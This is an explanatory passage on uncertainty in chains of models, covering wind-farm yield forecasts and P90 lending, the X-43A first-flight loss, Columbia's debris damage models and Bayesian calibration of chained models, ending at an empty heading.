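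The team making the estimate also matters. In *An independent analysis of bias sources and variability*, Todd, Optis and colleagues (2022) gave eight consultancies identical data for ten North American wind plants. The consultancies tended to overestimate both the gross energy and the losses, so on average their net estimates were close to the actual output. For example, if the true gross energy is 100 and the true loss is 15%, the net energy is 85. An estimate of 106 with a loss of 19.8% gives almost the same result. The two errors' effects on net energy have negative covariance, and correcting only one stage would stop them from offsetting each other. The results for individual plants still varied widely. Differences between consultants were enough to change the estimated lifetime cost of a plant's electricity by up to $10 per megawatt-hour.

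### P50, P90 and the loan

The *P50* is the output that the farm has a 50% chance of exceeding, and the *P90* is the output it has a 90% chance of exceeding. P90 is therefore the lower figure, which can confuse people used to percentiles, since it's the 10th percentile of the distribution. If the distribution is normal,

$$P90 = P50 - 1.28\,\sigma .$$

For a farm with a P50 of 100 gigawatt-hours a year, treating the errors in the five stages as independent gives a P90 of about 86 gigawatt-hours. Including the correlations between them lowers the P90 to about 75.

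A lender wants to know whether the farm could still make its loan payments if its output were low. *Biases in preconstruction estimates of wind plant annual energy production* (Hammond and Simley, 2026) reports that the P90 for a 20-year average typically decides whether a project is financially viable. Other investors use the 10-year P90 or the single-year P99 to judge the risk of default. (The paper gives the P90 as 2.32 standard deviations below the P50, but 2.32 is the factor for P99.) If the lender sized the loan in proportion to P90, including the correlations would reduce our farm's loan by about 12%. If the correlations are real and the analysts leave them out, the lender relies on a P90 of 86, and the farm has a 23% chance of falling short of it instead of 10%.

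Good and bad wind years largely cancel out over two decades, but a sensor that read 1% high makes the forecast too high every year.

Analysts mostly leave the correlations out. Bodini and Optis (2020), in *Operational-based annual energy production uncertainty*, found that every guide they consulted for pre-construction estimates treats the uncertainties as uncorrelated. The Danish review reports that the working group writing an international standard for these estimates decided to do the same for simple calculations, although some correlations, such as the one between the two extrapolations, are known not to be zero.

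Bodini and Optis tested the assumption on 472 operating US plants. Ignoring the correlations among five sources of uncertainty understated the total by 0.1 percentage points on average and 0.5 at most. This result is weak evidence about the forecasting chain. Their correlations measure whether plants with a large uncertainty from one source also have a large one from another, but the formula above depends on whether the errors at a given plant tend to have the same sign. Correlation also had little to add because year-to-year variation in the wind, at 4.1%, outweighed the other four sources, which were between 0.4% and 1.5%. In addition, metered output had already replaced most of the chain at these plants. Bodini and Optis left the pre-construction stages to future work.

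Analysts who don't know the correlations can bound the total error with a probability box instead of assuming the correlations are zero. They can also try to reduce the correlations, for example by using two masts that each represent half the farm. A 4% error then falls to 2.8% if the masts' errors are independent, but stays at 4% if both have the same fault.

### What operating farms have produced

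The industry used to overpredict wind farms' output, and for a while it seemed to have stopped. Lee and Fields collected 63 published averages of the P50 error, many of them from conference presentations. The overprediction shrank towards zero over the years, though the trend was not strictly statistically significant. The errors of individual farms remained large, with a standard deviation that averaged 6.6% in the 15 studies that reported one.

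Their selection rule probably makes the industry's forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were, because when a study gave several errors for one year, they took the one closest to zero. Todd and colleagues add that consultants usually check their estimates with their own data, which can introduce confirmation and selection bias. However, their independent test of ten plants also found an average error near zero, though they had picked plants on fairly simple terrain. The Danish review plots more than 100 projects from two large companies, dating from 2005 to 2014, which fell short of forecast by only about 1.6%. Actual errors were about as large as the companies had stated when the stated uncertainty was below about 7%, and smaller than stated when it was higher.

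The newest study, by Hammond and Simley, is less favourable. They used monthly reports from the owners of 94 wind plants in six countries, 76 of them in the United States, to compare 707 plant-years of operation with 115 pre-construction estimates. For each plant they added back the energy lost to breakdowns and curtailment, related monthly energy to the weather, and used the long-term weather record to calculate output in a typical year. Output calculated this way averaged 6.6% to 7.4% below the P50, depending on which plants and years they counted. An earlier NREL study using the same general method found a shortfall of 5.5% to 6.7%.

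The errors also varied more than the consultants had estimated. For long-term output, their average stated uncertainty was 7.5%, but the standard deviation of the actual errors was between 11.4% and 13.1%. Some of that spread comes from the operating estimates, which are themselves uncertain by about 5%, but removing that uncertainty still leaves about 11%. Hammond and Simley had also dropped five plants with the most extreme results because the weather data could not represent their sites. The match was better for a single year, with a stated uncertainty of 10.5% and an observed standard deviation of 11.9% to 13.7%.

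The two comparisons together suggest why. Subtracting the long-term variance from the one-year variance should leave the year-to-year variation in the wind. This comes to about 7% using the consultants' averages, but about 4% using the observed errors, which is close to what Bodini and Optis found. So the consultants seem to have attributed too much of their uncertainty to the weather, which averages out over the life of a loan, and too little to errors that stay with a site.

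### Too high, too narrow, or both

A P50 that is too high and a spread that is too narrow both make the P90 too high, but they need different remedies. With the study's rough averages, a P50 of 100 and a stated uncertainty of 7.5% give a P90 of 90.4, assuming normally distributed errors. If the true average were 93 and the spread were correct, the farm would exceed 90.4 with a probability of 64%. If the P50 were correct but the true spread were 12%, the probability would be 79%. With both errors, it would be 59%. Hammond and Simley found that long-term P90s were really between P65 and P69. The agreement is rough because actual errors don't follow a normal distribution, but the P50 error clearly accounts for most of the drop from 90%.

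Leaving out the covariance between stages can account for the narrow spread. In the five-stage example, an average correlation of 0.3 between stages would raise the total uncertainty from 7.5% to about 11%. But the consultants may also have underestimated the uncertainty in individual stages or left out a source of uncertainty, and the operating data can't distinguish between these explanations.

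Covariance doesn't change the average, so the high P50 must have another cause. One possibility is another chain error, because putting an average wind speed through a power curve near full power overestimates output. Another is that many forecasters make the same error. If the errors of 94 plants were independent and averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 12%, their average would typically be only about 1.2% either way, far less than 7%. A lender can't remove an error shared by all the forecasts by spreading loans over more wind farms.

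Other causes lie outside the chain of calculations:

- **Availability** explains little. For the projects with usable figures, the loss was on average 1 percentage point more than forecast, and the median difference was 0.22 points.
- **Curtailment** is harder to judge. Of 36 estimates that gave loss figures, 31 assumed no curtailment at all, and many stated outright that they did not consider cuts ordered by the grid. Hammond and Simley's procedure adds curtailed energy back and, as they list the steps, doesn't subtract it again. If so, curtailment can't be the source of the 7%, but it would make the owners' real shortfall larger.
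- **New neighbours** may matter more. A wind farm that somebody builds upwind years later takes energy that no forecaster had counted as lost. The authors suspect this of contributing and have not measured it.

### Whether better methods closed the gap

Consultancies responded to the early overpredictions by changing their methods. Lee and Fields found 17 cases where an organisation had published its error before and after a change, and the error fell in most of them. In two studies the error grew after the forecasters tried to account for long-term variation in windiness. A more recent correction is for *blockage*, the slowing of the wind in front of a wind farm, which reduces yearly output by less than 5%. Better wake and blockage models should lower a P50 that is too high, but considerable uncertainty remains. The wake loss is uncertain by 15% to 40% of its size, so a predicted loss of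 10% could be off by 1.5 to 4 percentage points of output.

Many consultancies also *back-cast*, running today's method on the original data from farms that already operate. *Offshore Backcast Wind Energy Methods Validation*, by the consultancy UL Solutions, covers 30 offshore projects and 112 farm-years. UL Solutions adjusted the operating data for windiness and unusual events, and for some projects kept only periods when the wakes from neighbouring farms were consistent. Excluding the other periods makes sense for testing a wake model, but the lender bears the risk of those periods too. If a consultancy then adjusts its method until the average error is zero, it has calibrated the method, and only farms outside the back-cast can validate it.

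The third response was a common list of uncertainties. The standards group, which has about 100 members, sorted them into five categories for the wind and one for the plant's performance, and assigned values according to site conditions. Shared categories make it easier to compare consultants and to see which uncertainties have a common cause. The standard has been slow to appear. The International Electrotechnical Commission's project record, *Wind energy generation systems*, lists the first attempt at the energy-yield part as deleted in July 2023, and the Danish review still called it "emerging" in 2025.

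Hammond and Simley's evidence suggests that forecasts still overpredict output. They found no clear difference in overprediction between plants that began operating before methods changed in 2011 and later ones. Overprediction was worse for plants from 2019 onwards, although there were few of these. Most of their plants started up between 2012 and 2017, so the results are weak evidence about the newest wake and blockage models. Todd and colleagues' near-zero average error may be a better guide to those models, but it comes from ten plants.

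A larger test is under way. At a 2026 industry workshop, Bjarke Tobias Olsen of the Technical University of Denmark described a mass comparison of wind farm models with operating data, according to WindEurope's *Presentations* (2026). He said that most validation so far had used single sites or public datasets. The obstacle is access to the data. *Wind Plant Performance Prediction Benchmark Phase 1*, NREL's report on the project behind the ten-plant study, mentions "historical opposition to sharing data within industry", and Hammond and Simley had to keep the plant owners' reports and the consultants' estimates confidential.

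## Models used outside the range they were calibrated for: the X-43A and Columbia

Even an accurate input can cause an error if it is outside the next model's calibration range. Red River forecasters had this problem in 1997, when the predicted flow was above the range of their rating curve.

Suppose engineers fit a river model to floods with flows between 100 and 400 cubic metres per second. The level was about 2 m at the lowest flow and 4 m at the highest, and the measurements scatter by about 20 cm. With $h$ for the level in metres and $Q$ for the flow, two simple formulas pass through both ends:

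$$h = 0.2\sqrt{Q} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h = \tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{Q}{150}.$$

Between 100 and 400 the formulas never differ by more than 17 cm, so the data can't show which one is right. At a flow of 900, the first gives 6.0 m and the second 7.3 m. Now suppose the runoff model predicts a flow of 900, and is correct. Whichever formula the river modellers chose, they will get one level, with the same 20 cm of scatter attached to it as at a flow of 300. Nothing in the output shows that the flow was more than twice the largest one in the calibration data. (Oberkampf and Roy's method, the subject of a later section, widens the stated uncertainty as a prediction moves away from the data.)

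The engineers who fitted the formula would probably notice that a flow of 900 was outside its range. In a chain, though, the flow comes from another program or team, and the person running the river model may not know which floods were used to fit the formula. Two examples of this problem are NASA's loss of the unpiloted X-43A research aircraft in 2001 and of the space shuttle Columbia, with its crew, in 2003.

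### The first flight of the X-43A

The X-43A was a 12-foot aircraft that NASA built to test a *scramjet*, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. The test required a speed of about seven times the speed of sound (Mach 7), so the aircraft rode on the front of a rocket. The rocket was a modified first stage of Pegasus, a satellite launcher that is normally dropped from an aircraft in flight.

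On 2 June 2001 a B-52 bomber dropped the rocket and the X-43A over the Pacific. According to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), about 11.5 seconds after the drop, as the rocket neared the speed of sound, it began to roll from side to side 2.5 times a second, swinging further each time. At 13 seconds the motor that turned the rudder stalled. Half a second later a fin broke off, and at 48.6 seconds safety staff destroyed the vehicle.

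Before the flight, analysts had predicted the rocket's stability with two system-level models, a simplified linear analysis and a full flight simulation. Both drew on separate models of the fin actuators (the motors and gears that turn the fins), the aerodynamics, the vehicle's mass, the engine thrust, the sensors and the autopilot. Some of these came from Pegasus and others were new. The investigators later found errors in the fin actuator, aerodynamic and mass models.

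The rocket flew through much denser air than Pegasus normally does. Pegasus starts at 40,000 feet and Mach 0.8, and its first stage finishes at more than Mach 7. Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill, in *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test*, explain that the project needed to arrive at almost exactly Mach 7, so it chose to launch at 24,000 feet and Mach 0.5 to use up the surplus energy. (The investigation board gives a different reason, a limit on the weight that the B-52 could carry.)

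Aerodynamic forces on a vehicle are proportional to the *dynamic pressure*, $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$, where $\rho$ is the air density and $v$ the speed. At Mach 1 the dynamic pressure on the X-43A's rocket was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus. At a given fin angle, the turning force on the rocket and the air's load on the fin's motor were therefore both about 2.2 times as large. No Pegasus flight had tested the inherited models under such loads.

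### Gain margin

The autopilot steadies the rocket by feedback. Sensors measure the roll, the autopilot computes a correction, and the actuators turn the fins to roll the rocket back. Each step takes a little time. The delay hardly matters when the rocket rolls back and forth slowly, but at some higher frequency the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the rocket the way it is already going.

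Whether that is dangerous depends on the *loop gain*, the size of the roll that the correction produces divided by the size of the roll that prompted it. If the loop gain at that frequency is 0.5, the oscillation halves on each trip around the loop and dies away. If it is above 1, the oscillation grows. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop gain could rise before it reaches 1. Engineers state it in decibels:

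$$\text{gain margin} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{1}{|L|},$$

where $|L|$ is the loop gain at the frequency where the correction is half a cycle late. NASA required 6 decibels, which means that the fins could be twice as effective as expected before the rocket became unstable. The prediction for roll before the flight was 8 decibels, a factor of 2.5. When the investigators corrected the models, they got less than 2 decibels, a factor of less than 1.26.

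The increase in dynamic pressure from 300 to 650 would by itself use up 6.7 decibels. The designers could compensate by having the autopilot command smaller fin movements, but how much smaller depended on how the fins and their motors would respond, which they took from the models. The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board concluded that the main cause of the growing oscillation was too much gain in the control system.

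The actuator models underestimated how far the mechanism gives under load and misrepresented some of its electronic and mechanical parts. In the aerodynamic model, the team made a mistake when incorporating wind-tunnel data, misread other results because it had too little data, and left out the changes that the heat protection made to the rocket's outer shape. Errors in the vehicle's mass mattered less.

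Some of these faults, such as the mistake in handling wind-tunnel data, would have been faults at any dynamic pressure. But an ordinary Pegasus flight could tolerate errors that this one could not, and a mechanism that bends under load will bend more under twice the load. There had been a warning in March 1999, when a Pegasus carrying a NASA satellite called WIRE rolled and yawed sharply near the speed of sound, then recovered and reached the right orbit. Engineers changed the autopilot and improved the aerodynamic and actuator models. The Pegasus flights that followed succeeded, but all of them flew at lower dynamic pressure than the X-43A flight.

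### Why the corrected models still predicted a stable flight

The corrected models still had a small margin of 2 decibels, so they predicted that the rocket would fly. The investigators could reproduce the loss only when they included every modelling error and varied the uncertain parameters. They listed too little variation of the parameters before the flight as a major contributor, alongside the errors in the actuator and aerodynamic models.

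A rough calculation shows how the two problems combine. Suppose, for illustration, that the uncertain parameters gave the margin a standard deviation of 2 decibels. If the margin were normally distributed around the predicted 8 decibels, instability would be four standard deviations away, with a chance of about 1 in 30,000. The chance would be 16% if the distribution were centered on a corrected value of 2 decibels. An analyst who trusted the 8 decibels would have had little reason to worry about parameter uncertainty that is a serious risk at 2 decibels.

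The reconstruction is limited because nobody tried to recover the wreckage from under 1,200 feet of water, and because matching a simulation to a single flight calibrates it but does not validate it. However, the investigators also ran mechanical tests on the fin system and tested a scale model in a wind tunnel, so the corrections did not come only from tuning. Outsiders can't check the size of each error because NASA (2003) withheld the two chapters with the detailed findings, citing export controls, companies' proprietary information and pre-decisional material.

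### What NASA changed before flying again

NASA's engineers first brought the rocket's flight conditions closer to those of earlier Pegasus flights. According to Marshall and colleagues, the engineers removed about 3,400 pounds of propellant so that the rocket could start at 40,000 feet and about Mach 0.8 without overshooting Mach 7. This lowered the dynamic pressure near the speed of sound. They also added a second motor to each fin actuator, which doubled the torque the actuator could handle.

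The X-43A project also extensively updated the aerodynamic and actuator models. The investigation and the preparations for the next flight included eleven new rounds of wind-tunnel tests. The project commissioned independent simulations of the boost and of the X-43A's separation from the rocket, and outside specialists in each discipline reviewed the work as it progressed.

The second flight, on 27 March 2004, succeeded. The rocket delivered the X-43A at Mach 6.95 against a target of 7.08, and the scramjet performed very close to the predictions. Since NASA made all the changes at once, the flight's success doesn't show which of them mattered most.

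Despite all this checking, the X-43A took longer than predicted after separation to reach the right angle for the engine test. Marshall and colleagues attribute the delay to a probable error in the calculated *trim pitching moment*, the tendency of the nose to swing up or down. The database of separation forces included no uncertainty for this moment, so the simulations did not cover the delay. The aircraft still reached the angle in time for the test.

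The third X-43A was to fly at Mach 10. Engineers had corrected the actuator problem, but according to *The X-43 Fin Actuation System Problem*, a NASA history, another failure then raised new doubts about the design and concern that the flight might be lost. The aircraft flew successfully in November 2004.

### Columbia's chain of models

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, very hot air entered the wing through the hole the foam had made and melted its structure. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, and all seven died.

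Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch. NASA and two contractors, Boeing and United Space Alliance, formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. In an email reprinted in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, wrote that the analysts used a range of possible debris paths, "followed by serial results" from a damage model, a thermal analysis and a stress analysis.

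Boeing's analysts first used the launch footage to estimate the debris's size, speed and angle of impact. They estimated that it measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches, and that it hit at about 750 feet per second and at an angle of less than 20 degrees. The Board later called these estimates remarkably accurate.

The next model, the *transport analysis*, estimated where the airflow might have carried the debris. It produced 15 possible strike regions, each with an impact angle. Twelve were on the heat-resistant tiles that cover the underside of the wing. Only one was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. The leading edge is made of *reinforced carbon-carbon* panels, a hard and brittle composite.

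Where the debris struck mattered because the wing's leading edge curves. Debris moving almost parallel to the shuttle's body would hit the flat tiles at about 5 degrees and the leading edge at about 21. At 750 feet per second, its speed perpendicular to the surface would be about 65 feet per second at the tiles and about 270 at the leading edge.

The analysts then needed to know how deep the damage would go. They had one formula for tiles and another for the leading edge, and the debris was far outside the range of the data used to calibrate either one.

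### Crater and the tiles

The tile model, called Crater, began in 1966 as an equation for the damage that tiny meteoroids would do to Apollo spacecraft. Engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. It gives the depth $p$ of the hole as

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\; d\; \rho_P^{0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}},$$

where $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, $V$ is its speed into the surface, $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the strength and density of the tile. The constant 0.0195 comes from fitting the formula to tests.

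Those tests used pieces of no more than 3 cubic inches, fired or dropped at single tiles. NASA did not test larger pieces because it didn't believe that any could hit the shuttle. The Board compared the range for which engineers had validated Crater with the values for Columbia:

| Quantity | Validated range | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
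| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume of test pieces (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

Checking the formula's inputs one at a time can understate how far the debris was outside the tested range. Three of the first four inputs were in range and the diameter was too large by a factor of three, but the debris had 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. The team's own estimate during the flight was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the test piece's volume.

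The Crater formula can be calculated for such a piece as easily as for any other. At the same speed and density, and with the same tile, it predicts a hole about 11 times deeper for the cylinder the analysts assumed, 6 inches across and 20 inches long, than for the largest cylinder in the tests. No evidence supported that factor. The team later used a slide stating that the speed at which foam starts to penetrate depends on the size of the piece. The only example on the slide was 200 feet per second for 3 cubic inches.

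The Boeing engineer who ran Crater was certified to use it, but had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it here. Responsibility for these analyses had just moved from Boeing's office in Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and nobody consulted the more experienced analysts in California.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this prediction for two reasons. In the tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris made, so engineers called it "conservative". The formula also ignored the *densified layer*, a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

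Engineers had two reasons for discounting Crater's prediction of severe tile damage to Columbia. The first was that Crater had overestimated damage in the past, but this was known only for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam that struck Columbia was about 400 times larger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that Crater's precision is unknown outside its validated limits. Its errors could therefore have gone in either direction. The second reason was that Crater did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. This had some physical basis, but nobody had tested whether that layer could stop a piece of foam this large.

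The team's judgement then became an input to the next model. In the last case the team analysed, near the landing-gear door, Rocha's email defined the damage as a gouge about 7 inches wide and 30 inches long that reached down to the densified layer. For a gouge of that depth, the thermal and stress analyses predicted some loosening of the metal skin but no burn-through. That may well have been right for that gouge, but Crater, the damage model, had predicted a deeper hole. The finding of no burn-through depended on the depth the team had used in place of Crater's.

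### The leading edge

The model for the leading edge resembled Crater. Engineers had calibrated the leading-edge model in 1984 by firing ice cylinders, 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, at carbon-carbon panels, because they considered ice the only realistic threat. The model was meant to help designers decide how thick the panels should be.

According to this model, ice would penetrate the panel at angles above 15 degrees, and the one leading-edge case from the transport analysis was at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this conclusion, but nobody analysed the leading edge further.

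The argument that the foam would do less damage because it was less dense than ice looks much weaker once size is included, since the extrapolation changed both density and size. Ice weighs about 57 pounds per cubic foot, about 24 times the density of the foam, but the foam had more than 500 times the volume of the test cylinder, which made it about 22 times heavier. Mass alone doesn't settle the question, since foam crushes on impact and spreads the load.

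After the accident, the Board had foam fired from a gas gun at real panels. A 1.67-pound block at 777 feet per second made a hole of about 16 by 17 inches in a panel that had flown 26 missions on the shuttle Atlantis. An earlier shot at a panel from a different position on the wing caused a 5.5-inch crack, and a rib in that panel failed at a lower stress than computer models had predicted. The shot that made the hole struck at 25.1 degrees, including 3 degrees to allow for the foam's spin. This was steeper than the team's 21 degrees, so the shot did not test their claim exactly, but it settled whether foam could break a panel.

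Two older assumptions lay behind the team's reasoning, according to the interim report of the Return to Flight Task Group, which reviewed NASA's preparations for flying the shuttle again. People at NASA had long believed that the airflow would carry loose foam around the leading edge, and that foam was too light to puncture carbon-carbon. Both beliefs were wrong. The first affected the stage of the chain that predicts where debris goes, and the second affected the stage that predicts what it does on impact. Each belief made the other seem less important to check.

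### What the managers heard

At 7 a.m. on 24 January the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the flight. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the debris had hit, and that they had used Crater on a piece hundreds of times larger than those in its database. But one of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line compared the volume of the debris, 1,920 cubic inches, with the 3 cubic inches of the test pieces. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose analysis the Board reprinted, suggested a title about the "irrelevance" of the models instead.

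An hour later McCormack summarised the 40-minute briefing for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool". He said there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle, which are all inputs, but that the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. In the transcript he does not mention that the debris was outside Crater's range, that Crater had predicted a hole through the tile, or that the leading-edge model implied penetration above 15 degrees. His only remark about the leading edge was that they saw no issue if the debris had hit it.

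Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated the result as meaning there would be no burn-through and therefore no catastrophic damage, and McCormack agreed. The engineering log recorded that there appeared to be no safety issue for the flight. The official minutes did not mention the debris.

The Board found that nobody had ever presented or discussed the assumptions in full, or their uncertainties, with either group of managers. The finding appears in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, a compilation of the Board's conclusions. In the Board's view, the engineers should have given a numerical range of uncertainty, and the managers should have demanded one. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, which reproduces the Board's account of the flight, adds that suitable tools were available and in routine use. But no tool could have produced a well-founded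 range from tests on 3-cubic-inch pieces. An honest statement would have been that the tests could not rule out a hole through the wing. (NASA's later modelling standard, which a later section describes, deals with how analysts should report such limits.)

### How much the models explain

Both damage models used for Columbia produced warnings, and the engineers overrode both. They were right that the models were unreliable for debris of this size, but that was no reason to believe the opposite result. Output from outside a model's calibrated range is not good evidence of either danger or safety, but the engineers used their doubts only to dismiss the warnings.

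The whole team wanted pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites. Rocha wrote that without them, the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", with no way to narrow the range. NASA staff made three separate requests for images. One request reached the Defense Department on 22 January, but NASA withdrew it within 90 minutes, after Ham asked who required the pictures and found no official requirement.

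Managers had played down the danger before any analysis began. Foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the flights that had usable pictures, and shuttles had always returned. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe, so a clear statement that Crater was being used outside its calibrated range might not have changed the decision.

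The Board concluded that the information available during the flight, despite the poor film, was adequate to determine the foam's effect on both the tiles and the leading edge. Crater's result came over the weekend of 18 and 19 January, the third and fourth days of the flight. The Board found that NASA might have been able to prepare Atlantis in time to reach the crew if managers had been certain of catastrophic damage before the seventh day.

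NASA kept relying on Crater after the accident, and one of its working groups wanted to use the Board's foam tests to validate it. The Board called Crater inadequate and told NASA to develop and validate models based on the physics of impact. Before then, according to the Return to Flight Task Group, "surprisingly little" had been known about how much impact the leading edge could take. When shuttles flew again in 2005, NASA had dozens of new models of how debris comes off the tank, where it travels and what damage it does, according to a status report published by SpaceRef. It had also added cameras, sensors and a boom that let a crew inspect their own shuttle in orbit.

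## Calibrating one model on the output of another

The engineers knew the size and speed of the debris used in the tests behind Crater, but people who calibrate a later stage of a chain often have no measurements of its input. A river team may have forty years of recorded water levels but no record of the flows, so it feeds the runoff model's computed flows into the river model and adjusts the roughness of the riverbed until the computed levels match the recorded ones. The resulting roughness depends on the runoff model's errors.

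### Compensating errors

Suppose the true relations in a two-stage chain are

$$y = 2x, \qquad z = 3y,$$

so that $z = 6x$. Stage 1 is 10% too low and gives $y = 1.8x$. The engineers don't know this. They have measurements of $x$ and $z$ but none of $y$, and they tune the factor in stage 2 until the chain's output matches the measured $z$. They get $6/1.8 = 3.33$. The chain now fits every measurement, and both of its stages are wrong.

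More measurements of $x$ and $z$ will not reveal the problem, because any two factors whose product is 6 fit equally well. The problem appears when someone changes one of the stages. If another team corrects stage 1 to $y = 2x$, the chain gives $6.67x$, which is 11% too high. The corrected model then looks worse than the faulty one, so the team may well undo the correction. The same 11% error appears if someone uses stage 2 on its own with a measured $y$.

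The errors may also stop cancelling in the original chain when the input changes. Suppose stage 1 gives $y = 2x - 1$, and the engineers tune stage 2 at $x = 5$, where stage 1 gives 9 instead of 10. The factor is again 3.33, and the chain gives the correct 30. At $x = 20$, stage 1 gives 39, and the chain gives 130 instead of the correct 120.

A few measurements of $y$ would expose all of this. For the river team, that means measuring the flow during some of the floods.

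### A term for the model's own error

Ordinary calibration treats any mismatch between a model and the measurements as measurement noise. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan added a separate term for the model's own error, in what Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, calls perhaps the most widely cited explicit treatment of the problem. In its simplest form, their equation for a measurement $z_i$ taken under conditions $x_i$ is

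$$z_i = f(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $f(x_i,\theta)$ is the model's output with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the measurement noise. The *model discrepancy* $\delta(x)$ is the gap that remains between the model and reality even at the best parameter values. Its shape is unknown, so statisticians usually represent it by a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. A curve's heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and heights at neighbouring points are strongly correlated.

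Kennedy and O'Hagan's method is a form of *Bayesian calibration*. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the parameters before anyone looks at the data. It multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, the probability of the measurements at each parameter value, and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The result is the *posterior*, the probability distribution of the parameters given the data.

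Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, show what can happen without $\delta$. They generate 100 measurements, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, from the curve

$$1 + x + 0.1\,(x^2 + x^3)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 2, and calibrate a straight line $c_0 + c_1x$ on them. The line fits best with an intercept of about 0.77 and a slope of about 1.56, although the true coefficients are both 1. The calibration gives each a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so the true slope is more than 50 standard deviations from the estimate. At $x = 4$ the line predicts 7.0, give or take 0.1, and the true value is 13. Taking more measurements between 0 and 2 would make the stated uncertainty smaller and leave the error as it is.

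Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan made the same point in 2014, using a simple machine that loses work to friction and a model that ignores the friction. When they left out the discrepancy term $\delta$, they got a confident but wrong estimate of the machine's efficiency. Adding $\delta$ as a general-purpose Gaussian process corrected the predictions inside the range of the data, but they recovered the true efficiency only when they also supplied realistic information about how the discrepancy behaves.

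Adding the discrepancy term $\delta$ does not by itself let the measurements determine $\theta$, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. If the model is $f = \theta x$, raising $\theta$ by 0.1 and subtracting $0.1x$ from $\delta$ leaves $f + \delta$ unchanged.

### Plug-in, joint and cut calibration

Now suppose that engineers have measurements of both stages. Let $\lambda$ stand for the parameters of stage 1 and $\theta$ for those of stage 2. Let $w$ be the measurements of stage 1's output and $z$ the measurements of the final output. Baldé, Damblin and colleagues (2023), in *A Gaussian process and linear-based method for computing cut distributions*, use a small example in which stage 1 produces the number $\lambda$ itself and stage 2 computes

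$$z = x\lambda + \theta ,$$

where $x$ is a known setting. The true values are $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\theta = 0.9$. There are 15 measurements of each output, with a noise variance of 0.15, so an average of 15 has a standard deviation of 0.1.

In *plug-in calibration*, the engineers treat the average of $w$ as the exact value of $\lambda$ and fit $\theta$ to $z$. If they measured $z$ only at $x = 5$ and had no strong prior on $\theta$, the calculated standard deviation of $\theta$ is 0.1. But if that value of $\lambda$ is 0.1 too high, the fit makes $\theta$ 0.5 too low, so the correct standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.51$. For a prediction at $x = 5$, the two errors cancel, so ignoring the uncertainty in $\lambda$ does no harm. For a prediction at $x = 10$, the standard deviation should be 0.51, but plug-in calibration gives 0.1.

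In *joint calibration*, the engineers fit both parameters to all the data at once. The posterior splits into two factors:

$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(\theta, \lambda \mid w, z) = \pi(\theta \mid \lambda, z)\;\pi(\lambda \mid w, z) .$$

The second factor contains $z$, so measurements of the final output influence the estimate of stage 1's parameter $\lambda$. These measurements are useful if stage 2 is correct, but if it is faulty, joint calibration can distort $\lambda$ to compensate.

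The *cut distribution* removes that influence by dropping $z$ from the second factor:

$$\pi_{\text{cut}}(\theta, \lambda \mid w, z) = \pi(\theta \mid \lambda, z)\;\pi(\lambda \mid w) .$$

To draw from it, the engineers can proceed as follows:

1. Calibrate stage 1 on $w$ alone, which gives $\pi(\lambda \mid w)$.
2. Draw a value $\lambda_i$ from that distribution.
3. Run stage 1 with $\lambda_i$, calibrate stage 2 on $z$ with that output as its input, and draw a value $\theta_i$ from the result.
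4. Store $\lambda_i$ and $\theta_i$ as a pair, and repeat from step 2 many times.

To make a prediction, the modellers run the whole chain once with each pair of $\lambda$ and $\theta$ and look at the spread of the results. They have to keep the pairs together, because shuffling the values could combine a $\theta$ tuned for a high $\lambda$ with a low $\lambda$. At $x = 5$, this would raise the standard deviation of the prediction from 0.1 to about 0.71.

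### What cutting gives up

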